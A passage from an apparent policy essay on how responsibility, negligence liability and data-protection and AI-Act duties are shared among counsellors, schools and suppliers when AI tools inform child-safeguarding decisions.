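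Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for a time, but expects combat to become too fast for human decisions. Safeguarding rarely moves at that speed, though a staff shortage can also leave too little time to decide. His example of a fighter pilot is closer to the counsellor's position. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but relies on a computer display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the label is wrong. A counsellor who reads an AI summary of a child's file similarly depends on software, but can usually open the file or talk to the child, and so has less of an excuse if the summary is wrong.

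### The case that there is no gap

Not everyone accepts that the responsibility gap exists. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

Kiener is concerned with who must answer for a harm, which is different from who deserves blame. On this view, a person is answerable if they caused a harm that they were obliged to guard against, even if they took every reasonable care. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that it had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear what happened from his side, to be assured that he took care and to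 have him acknowledge his part. Kiener calls this response the "next best thing" after failing to prevent the harm.

Some philosophers object that people are responsible only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver's accident did not. This objection does not apply to the counsellor, because the decision to ring a parent reflects the counsellor's judgement.

Several people would have to answer for the call that followed a proper check: the counsellor who made it, the DSL who kept the note where the tool could not find it, the head teacher who approved the purchase, and the supplier who designed a search that hid its limits. Each had some duty to guard against this kind of harm.

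Matthias and Kiener can therefore both be right about some cases, since several people may owe an answer even when nobody is to blame. In this case the supplier may well be at fault, because any competent designer could have foreseen that a search would miss a locked file, so it is not a clear example of a gap in blame. A better example would be a language model that produces a thousand faithful summaries and then drops a crucial sentence for no reason that anyone can discover. Even then, somebody would have chosen to use the model knowing that such errors happen.

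When many people are answerable, each can shift responsibility to the others. Kiener regards this as the real challenge, and a school can reduce it by deciding in advance who answers for what.

Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) suggests that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people embrace certain gaps in responsibility. This has an obvious appeal for a DSL who must risk either the child's trust or the child's safety and then live with the result. But handing the choice to software would leave the child with nobody to ask about it. Sharing the decision with a social worker also eases the DSL's burden, and the child can still ask someone about it.

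### What counts as control

If responsibility depends on control, a school needs to know what kind of control is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of control for weapons and then extends it to self-driving cars. It argues that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may have too little information, too few options or no understanding of what the system can do. It proposes two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

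*Tracking* means that the system responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter. For example, software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies did well, but it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. Tracking can be tested by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the output changes. A tool that suggests ringing whichever parent comes first on the contact list would fail, because it would make the same suggestion if that parent were violent. But the condition applies to people and software together, so the arrangement as a whole could pass if staff always ask the child about home and change the plan in response to the answer.

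*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one operating the system. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car deserves blame for the earlier decision to drink.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the same person to have both kinds of understanding. In their military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could easily happen in a school. The supplier knows that the search cannot open restricted files and assumes that staff will check those files themselves. The DSL expects to answer for any mistake but believes that the search covers everything.

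Operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible. A DSL should therefore find out which files a tool searches before using it on a real case, and the supplier should be able to answer clearly. These checks do not guarantee a good decision, since a DSL can have full control and still misjudge a parent.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

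The counsellor who approved an unread draft had little control, but their name is on the approval, and a person in that position tends to get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that they could only partly control, which protects the reputation of the technology.

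One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error.

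Elish argues that the operators received more of the blame than their share of the control would justify, not that they did nothing wrong. The same could happen to a DSL who rang a violent home after reading a summary that left out the old note. The DSL did make the call, but an inquiry that stopped there would not explain why the call seemed safe.

Aviation rules show how the definition of a working system can shift blame onto the person using it. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over in an emergency, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly. If it meets that standard and the plane still crashes, only the pilot appears to have failed. A supplier's contract could have the same effect if it required staff to review every output. The supplier could then say that the product had worked as intended and blame the reviewer for any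 mistake that got through.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents after technicians typed commands quickly and triggered a software fault. By the time the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. If the record shows staff workload and what was on the screen, an early inquiry can consider more than who approved the decision.

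Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and how American media covered them, so it shows that misplaced blame happens but not how often. Garrett, a social work academic in Galway, applies the idea to AI assistants in British social work and questions whether the human in the loop can really override them. In CELCIS's 2026 webinar *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?*, Beth Weaver of the University of Strathclyde called the evidence that people override or resist AI outputs "thin". She said staff may lack the authority to challenge an output or the time to check it. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County are an exception, but they could draw on the original records and the call itself.

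### Must a human decide, or only answer?

Software cannot be held responsible in the professional's place when something goes wrong. It has no licence or job to lose, owes the child no duty, and cannot suffer from sanctions. Sparrow allows that a future machine might be able to suffer, but people would then have duties towards it as well. Present software can generate an apology, but it gives up nothing by doing so and cannot make amends. The company that sells it can apologise and make amends by paying compensation and correcting the fault. This is a reason to hold people and institutions responsible, though not necessarily the counsellor.

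It is also not yet a reason for a human to make each decision. A head teacher can answer for a fire alarm that alerts the fire service automatically, even though nobody decides on each call. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that control doesn't require a person to act close to the event. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for machines whose actions they do not control. A head teacher could accept responsibility in this way for every message that software sends home, and would then have to answer to the governors for each one.

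But if the child asks, "Why did you tell my dad?", the head could explain why the school bought the software, but not why telling this parent had seemed right for this child, because nobody had considered that question. The software might supply reasons afterwards, but the head would be defending a decision that no one at the school had made. If the head had read those reasons and agreed with them before the parent was told, the head would have made the decision.

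The signature also doesn't make the message safer. Someone still has to find out what home is like now, and the child's objection can only help if it comes before the message is sent. These are better reasons to require a human decision than wanting someone to blame. They apply to breaking confidence, but much less to showing a crisis line's number, which does little harm if nobody needed it. For steps like that, it is enough for a named person to answer for how the school set up the software. If software could one day reliably determine whether a home is safe, part of the case for a human decision would weaken, but the child would still be owed a reason and a chance to object.

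### When full responsibility is fair

Social workers in England already assume full responsibility for what AI transcription tools produce, as Parker reports from the Ada Lovelace Institute's study. There is a good argument for this, since they were present for the conversation and a record that nobody vouches for is of little use to the next reader. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, research for the regulator Social Work England, found that many respondents agreed, but that in some workplaces it was unclear whether the social worker, the line manager or the developer was accountable for the software's output.

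The argument covers only mistakes that a social worker can see. Suppose a tool seriously understates a child's distress in one note out of 50, and a social worker uses it to write five notes a week. They will see the problem about once every ten weeks and may assume it is a one-off error. A council with 200 such social workers will receive about 20 of these notes a week and could find the pattern if it looked. The supplier could find it sooner, across all its customers. Parker warns that front-line staff may be taking on risks that they cannot assess or deal with, and adds that councils lack detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias.

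It is fair to hold professionals responsible only if they could have done what they are blamed for not doing. They need time to check the AI's output, access to the source, enough training to know what to look for, and permission to refuse the output. Many do not have all of these. In Social Work England's research, 86% of social workers who had graduated in the past five years said their education included no specific preparation for using AI. In the United States, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers and found that AI was fast becoming routine, with little clear guidance on its ethical use. Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace researchers expect that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk unless guidance and evaluation improve.

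A fairer division follows what each party was able to prevent.

| Failure | Who could best have prevented it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| A note records suicidal thoughts that the child had denied | The professional who was there | To read and correct the draft before signing |
| Staff approve drafts unread to meet a target | The employer | Enough time and staff, and no penalty for stopping |
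| Staff do not know that the tool cannot open some files | The supplier, then the employer | A plain warning on the screen, and training |
| Summaries regularly play down one group's distress | The supplier, with the employer's help | Testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and a warning to every customer |

Employers control most of the conditions that make a check possible. According to Social Work England's summary, their job is to buy tools responsibly, prepare staff, set policies, test the quality of outputs and supervise their use. Parker adds that they should protect the time transcription saves so staff can spend it on review. If a council fills that time with extra visits, it has little reason to blame a social worker who only skims the output.

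Staff who use their own AI tools take on more of the responsibility. About a quarter of the 155 social workers who answered the regulator's survey had used generative AI without direction from their employer. A counsellor who violates a clear policy by pasting the 14-year-old's disclosure into a public chatbot is responsible for that choice. If the school has no policy, its leaders share the blame for leaving the counsellor to guess.

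Suppliers know things that customers can't find out alone, such as how the product was tested and what changed in the latest update. They owe customers that information, a log of what the software displayed, and a prompt warning when they discover a fault. A clause that makes the user responsible for every error gives the supplier less reason to look for faults. It may also discourage staff from reporting mistakes if every report means accepting blame.

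The child should not have to wait for an explanation while these parties work out their shares of the responsibility. The DSL should explain first, because the child knows the school and has probably never heard of the supplier. In the case of the unread draft, the DSL would have to admit that the school sent a message nobody had read. The counsellor would then have to explain why they approved it, and the manager would have to explain why anyone was expected to approve 40 drafts an hour.

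## What does the law require, and who is liable?

A family that does not accept the school's explanation can sue for damages, complain to a regulator or report the professional to a licensing body. A lawsuit usually alleges negligence. ASCA's *Suicide* explains that the family must then prove four things: the defendant owed the child a duty, the defendant breached it, an injury occurred, and the breach caused the injury. The claim fails if any of these is missing, even if the defendant behaved badly.

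In the case of the phone call that led to violence, the injury may be the only element of the family's claim that nobody disputes. The school would struggle to deny that it owed the child reasonable care. Breach depends on whether a reasonable professional would have asked about home before calling. To prove causation, the family must show that the child would probably have been safe without the call, and the school may reply that the parent would have found out anyway.

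English courts do not normally find a professional negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, for reasons that withstand scrutiny. This test comes from a 1957 hospital case, *Bolam*, and later rulings that refined it. The two DSLs who disagreed about "fine now" could both pass it. A DSL who approved a letter home without reading it would probably fail, because responsible colleagues would be unlikely to defend that.

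### Eisel v. Board of Education

The best-known American case about counsellors who did not tell a parent is the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old middle school pupil, died in November 1988 in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl of the same age. According to her father's complaint, Nicole had told friends the week before that she intended to kill herself. Some of them told a school counsellor, who told Nicole's own counsellor. The two counsellors questioned Nicole, who denied saying it. They did not tell her parents or the school's administrators.

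Her father argued that he could have protected her if he had known. The trial judge ended the case early, ruling that the counsellors had no legal duty to intervene. Maryland's highest court reversed, holding that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are on notice of a pupil's suicidal intent. A jury could find that this included warning the father.

Foreseeability mattered most to the judges. The friends' reports were direct evidence of intent, and Nicole's denial did not necessarily make her death unforeseeable, since a teenager is more likely to confide in a friend than in a counsellor. The judges then compared the risk of a child's death with the burden on the counsellors, which was slight because a telephone call would have been enough. Confidentiality was no defence, because the school's own policy did not allow it when the concern was suicide.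 The court accepted the counsellors' argument that their work required discretion as relevant to whether they acted reasonably, but refused to treat it as grounds for complete immunity.

The court added that "even a relatively remote possibility of a suicide may be enough" to create a duty. ASCA expects counsellors to inform parents of relatively remote dangers, which echoes the court's wording.

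The judges did not decide whether the counsellors had done anything wrong. At that stage they had to assume that the father's allegations were true, although the two sides disputed whether the friends had told the counsellors anything before Nicole died. *Student Suicide* (Stone and Zirkel, 2012) reports that a jury later found the counsellors not liable. Two of the seven judges agreed only with the result and thought the court's general account of the duty might be too broad.

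The 14-year-old's case differs from Nicole's because the counsellor knows about self-harm but has no evidence that the child intends to die, and the duty in *Eisel* begins with notice of suicidal intent. If a classmate reported that the child had talked about dying, the child's denial would no longer carry much weight and the cases would look alike.

The other difference is the old note. The father's case assumed that the counsellors knew of nothing in his relationship with Nicole that would make it unreasonable to warn him. A recorded concern about violence at home could make a warning unreasonable, so *Eisel* is weak support for software that messages a parent automatically. The concern would not excuse doing nothing, because reasonable means can include contacting the other parent, emergency care or child protective services.

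If the note and the child's answers raise a suspicion of abuse, an American counsellor must report it, as ASCA's *Suicide and Child Abuse Reporting* stresses. Telling a parent does not fulfil this duty, and in states that require counsellors to make the report themselves, neither does telling a colleague.

### Why families rarely win

By 2012, Stone and Zirkel knew of no decision that had made an educator pay damages for a pupil's suicide, though they acknowledged that there might be unpublished cases and settlements. Many states give public schools and their staff immunity from negligence claims. In Illinois, for example, a mother's claim failed in 1997 because the immunity covered everything short of wilful or wanton misconduct. Other claims failed on causation. A Wisconsin court ruled in 1999 that suicide breaks the legal chain between a school's mistake and the death, an argument that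 Maryland's court had rejected.

One federal appeals court took a harder line in *Armijo v. Wagon Mound Public Schools* (1998). A principal suspended a pupil who had reportedly told an aide that he might be better off dead, and had a counsellor drive him home. His parents were out, and he died that day. The court let a civil rights claim go forward because a jury could find that staff had left him alone knowing he was suicidal. The danger came from something the school did, so the case is closer to a reckless call home than to a failure to call.

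More recently, a Massachusetts appeals court found a school district immune after a pupil's suicide. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Court says social worker, school district not liable in student suicide*, Debbie Helms of the Samaritans asked who was responsible if the counsellor and the school were not. Immunity from damages does not stop an employer from dismissing someone or a licensing board from investigating. In *Eisel*, the lawsuit named the counsellors, but the board would probably have paid any damages. Maryland law already protected board employees from personal liability unless they had acted with malice or gross negligence, while leaving the board open to a claim up to a limit.

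### What an alert does to "should have known"

The counsellors in *Eisel* could dispute what the friends had told them. Monitoring software records what it sent and when, so a school would find it harder to dispute what warning it received. If a member of staff opens an alert quoting a pupil's suicidal intent and does nothing, the school is on notice in almost the same way as if a friend had reported it.

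Liability is harder to determine when nobody opened the alert. The school will argue that no one knew, and the family will argue that someone should have. No published ruling appears to have decided this for a self-harm alert. The nearest analogy is a 2022 California appeal about a teacher who had a sexual relationship with a pupil. Deschenaux (2022) reports in *School District Not Liable for Negligence Based on Teacher's Sexual Relationship* that the district had no duty to review alarm data and video recordings to monitor everyone constantly.

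The analogy is less helpful to schools than it seems, because an alarm log is a by-product of locking a building, whereas a school buys self-harm alerts to find pupils at risk. American courts sometimes impose a duty on people who take on a protective task and then do it carelessly, especially if others relied on them. A school would have a weak defence if it told parents it watched for self-harm around the clock but had nobody reading alerts at weekends.

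Some products store only flagged activity, while others keep everything for administrators to search, according to The Regulatory Review. With a full archive, a family's lawyer could find messages that the software never flagged. Those messages alone shouldn't prove negligence, because no school could read everything, but they would if a teacher had already raised a concern and nobody searched the archive.

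The fact that most alerts are false is not a defence for ignoring one. American judges often ask whether the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. A private talk with a flagged pupil easily passes that test, but a call to a possibly violent home may not.

A school that tries to protect itself by knowing less will still hear concerns from pupils and teachers in person, and the remedy for an unread inbox is to have someone read it. Monitoring also carries legal risks. *Constitutional challenges to AI monitoring systems in public schools*, by the American law firm AALRR, describes two lawsuits over Gaggle. In one, nine current and former pupils in Lawrence, Kansas, allege that the district violated their constitutional rights by constantly scanning their documents and messages.

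### Does following the software protect anyone?

No general rule of negligence makes following AI advice a defence or rejecting it a breach. The advice is evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done. Most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, so researchers need experiments to measure how much this evidence sways people judging a case.

The most detailed experiments concern a radiologist who misses a brain bleed. Each mock juror read one version of the story and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

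| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its all-clear was wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| *Later study:* the AI found it; the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI | nearly 75% |
| *Later study:* the AI found it; the radiologist read the scan before and after the AI | 53% |

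Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with software that turned out to be right, but agreeing with software that was wrong gave no significant protection unless they also learned its error rate. The later study, from March 2026, supports having a counsellor record a judgement before seeing the software's. Far fewer of its 282 participants found a breach when the radiologist had done this, although the mistake and the result for the patient were the same. The first reading therefore made the radiologist look more careful, whether or not it would make real patients safer.

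A second line of research examines whether the advice was orthodox. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

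Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended standard care, Americans gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. Both German groups also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, and rated the two about the same when the advice was nonstandard.

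In the 14-year-old's case, these studies imply that a school would look bad later if it rejected a suggestion to ask about home first, because official guidance already recommends asking. Following a suggestion to ring a parent without asking would give the school little protection. The studies are only a rough guide to a school case, because they concern doctors, use one story each and record individual opinions without jury discussion.

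The radiology studies do show an unhealthy incentive. Grayson Baird, who worked on them, warns that fear of the consequences of disagreeing with AI pushes radiologists to agree, which puts patients through needless tests and anxiety. A DSL with the same fear might ring home whenever the software suggests it, which would protect the DSL's position but could harm the child.

### Where the software's share of the blame goes

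Software cannot be a defendant or pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do with the blame they would like to give AI. In the study, 199 Americans each divided fault in two invented cases, such as a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice. At first they could assign fault to the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault.

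The researchers then explained that the AI could bear no legal fault and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of these records, depending on how the researchers calculated it, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. In a safeguarding case the user would often be the counsellor, so this result gives some experimental support to Elish's worry that operators absorb blame for technology.

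Victims found partly at fault can lose some or all of their damages. Suppose a child's losses come to $100,000 and a jury shifts five percentage points of fault from the software to the child. The child recovers $5,000 less under comparative negligence, the more common American rule, and nothing under contributory negligence, which a few states keep. A child is less likely than an adult to be found at fault, because courts usually judge children by the care expected at their age.

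How much each defendant pays also depends on how the law divides liability. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the supplier is bankrupt, the child loses the supplier's share. Under joint and several liability, the child can collect the full damages from any defendant at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying joint and several liability to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims, but a school could end up paying for a supplier's mistake. They also describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, though only in certain discrimination cases.

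### How much human involvement data protection law requires

Unlike negligence law, data protection law can apply even when nobody is hurt. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

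In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to create, where adding any person to the decision would avoid the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman whom the court calls OQ sought information about her score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a number and the lender decided.

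The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* recounts the court's observation that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, neither the agency nor the bank would have owed the applicant the protections in Article 22, because the agency would have made no decision and a human would have made the bank's.

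A school could reproduce that arrangement by accident if an outside service scored pupils and staff rang home for every child marked "severe" without looking further. A court could treat the score as the decision if it accepted that a call home affects a child significantly enough. No court seems to have ruled on that. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, also states that automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child, though recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves.

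The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Section 80 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

The Act does not define "meaningful". *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, which contains section 80, lets ministers specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which LOTI, London's public sector technology office, produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. A counsellor who approves 40 drafts an hour without reading them would struggle to meet any of these criteria, and the software would then arguably be deciding alone in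 law.

If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards suit a refused loan, which a bank can reverse, but they are of little use to a child who learns of the decision only after a parent has been told, because the disclosure cannot be undone.

Stricter conditions apply to automated decisions that use sensitive data, which includes health information and therefore information about self-harm. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* says organisations should confirm their legal basis for these separately. Broadly, they need either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract behind the decision. A school would have to meet one of these conditions if it let software contact families by itself, but not if the DSL really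 made the decision.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what oversight involves, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

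Not every tool used with vulnerable children counts as high-risk. Annex III covers education, but only for admissions, the assessment of learning, placement and cheating in tests. The table applies Annex III to the tools discussed so far, and some of these classifications are arguable.

| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Search across a school's policies, or a draft case note | Usually not high-risk |
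| Alerts about self-harm in pupils' messages | Not on the list by name; the purpose and any profiling matter |
| A score that a public authority uses to decide who qualifies for an essential service | High-risk |
| Software that ranks emergency calls or patients needing emergency care | High-risk |
| Software that infers a pupil's emotions from face or voice | Prohibited in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |

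The second row shows a serious gap, because a missed alert can matter more to a child than a wrong grade. The rules could still cover a supplier if its product is a medical device. Otherwise, a school in Dublin or Berlin would have to secure the protections of Articles 14 and 26 in its contract with the supplier.

The duties for high-risk systems are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Systems on the Annex III list had been due to comply in August 2026, according to National Law Review, but now have until 2 December 2027. Systems within regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August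 2030. A council could therefore start using a welfare score in 2027 and have no duties under Article 26 for about three years, though the GDPR would apply throughout.

The same regulation softened the duty on AI training, which applies to all AI systems. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that staff have enough of it. A school that makes a genuine effort to teach its staff may now comply even if they still misunderstand the tool after a course, whereas before it could have been in breach.

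### England's product standards

England has more detailed expectations for schools, but these are guidance, not law. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (last updated 19 January 2026) sets product safety standards, mainly for developers and suppliers. Products that pupils use should detect signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help, spikes in use at night and phrases such as "no one will help". Depending on the signs, the product should direct the pupil to support or alert the designated safeguarding lead (DSL).

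The standards also address the risk of an alert going to a member of staff who has left. The product should require the DSL's contact details during set-up, confirm them before activation and send high-risk alerts within an agreed time. It should always direct a distressed pupil to human help and avoid language that suggests secrecy. The standards neither require nor recommend that the product contact parents, which fits the English procedure of going to the DSL first.

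The standards leave the school and supplier to settle what "an agreed timescale" means, and do not specify who receives the alert if the DSL is asleep. Under the standards, products should also alert the DSL to worrying patterns of emotional dependence, and give teachers reports on each pupil's level of personal engagement without revealing the content. A 14-year-old may consider even these reports a breach of privacy. Under the data regulator's code for children's services, which the standards cite, pupils should at least know they are being monitored.

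An English school that wanted a product like Alongside would have to consider whether it meets the standards. Under them, suppliers should avoid characters that suggest personhood and prompts that draw out personal or emotional disclosures. A cartoon llama that asks pupils about their troubles suggests personhood and draws out such disclosures. The standards seem to be written for tutoring software, and they include no separate rules for chatbots meant to provide emotional support.

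### State laws on AI therapy and the professional codes

Illinois took almost the opposite approach to distress detection. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping notes, if they remain fully responsible for the output. Clients must consent in writing before the software records or transcribes a session. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or produce treatment plans without review. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation.

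The Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". A feature could therefore meet England's standards even though an Illinois therapist may not use it. Whether the ban applies to a school counsellor depends on the counsellor's licence and whether the work counts as therapy. The Act exempts peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, and the supplier of a coping-skills chatbot might try to rely on that exemption.

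Nevada's 2025 law bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health functions of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, but allows them to use it for administrative help. California instead regulates companies that run companion chatbots. Since January 2026, these companies have needed a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. A DSL's counterpart in a US school district has to know which of these approaches the state has taken, because a product that is legal in one state may be illegal in another.

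Professional codes add duties that apply to practitioners wherever they work. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code makes counsellors responsible for the scoring, interpretation and use of assessments, even when technology does the scoring. Under that rule, a counsellor could not defend a decision by pointing to the software's risk rating. The association has been revising the code, so counsellors should check which edition is in force. Lawyers can use a code as evidence of what a reasonable colleague would have done, though breaking it does not automatically make someone liable.

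### Who is exposed, and to what

| | What they could face | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | A negligence claim, dismissal, action against their licence, fines under laws like Illinois's | Immunity in many American states; the employer usually pays damages |
| School or other employer | Claims over its own systems and its staff's mistakes; data protection penalties; constitutional suits in the United States | Immunity or caps in some states; causation is hard to prove |
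| Supplier | Claims in contract, negligence and product liability; EU duties for high-risk systems | Contract terms; a person's decision came between the product and the harm |

The supplier's legal liability is changing fastest. In Europe, at least, product liability law lets an injured person claim for a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It is unsettled whether Britain's equivalent 1987 law applies to software on its own. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, without deciding whether the company was liable.

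A human decision does not automatically free the supplier from liability, but the supplier will cite any click confirming that the DSL had checked. Such a click is evidence that someone saw the screen at a certain time, but most of the duties described here require more than that.

| Duty | What a click leaves undone |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care for this child | Finding out whether home is safe before anyone calls |
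| Reporting suspected abuse in the United States | Contacting the authorities |
| Meaningful human involvement in the UK | Considering the case, with the power to change the outcome |
| Oversight of high-risk systems in the EU | Training, authority and support, which the employer must provide |
| Responsibility for an assessment under a professional code | Interpreting the result for this client |

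A logged approval can even help the family's case. If a counsellor approved a letter four seconds after it appeared, the family can use the log to prove that nobody read it. A log of 40 such approvals every hour for months is also evidence against the school.

Schools should also read the clause on claims in the supplier's contract. Under British law, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. But a school can still agree to reimburse the supplier for claims, and could then have to pay for a software fault that its staff could not have detected.
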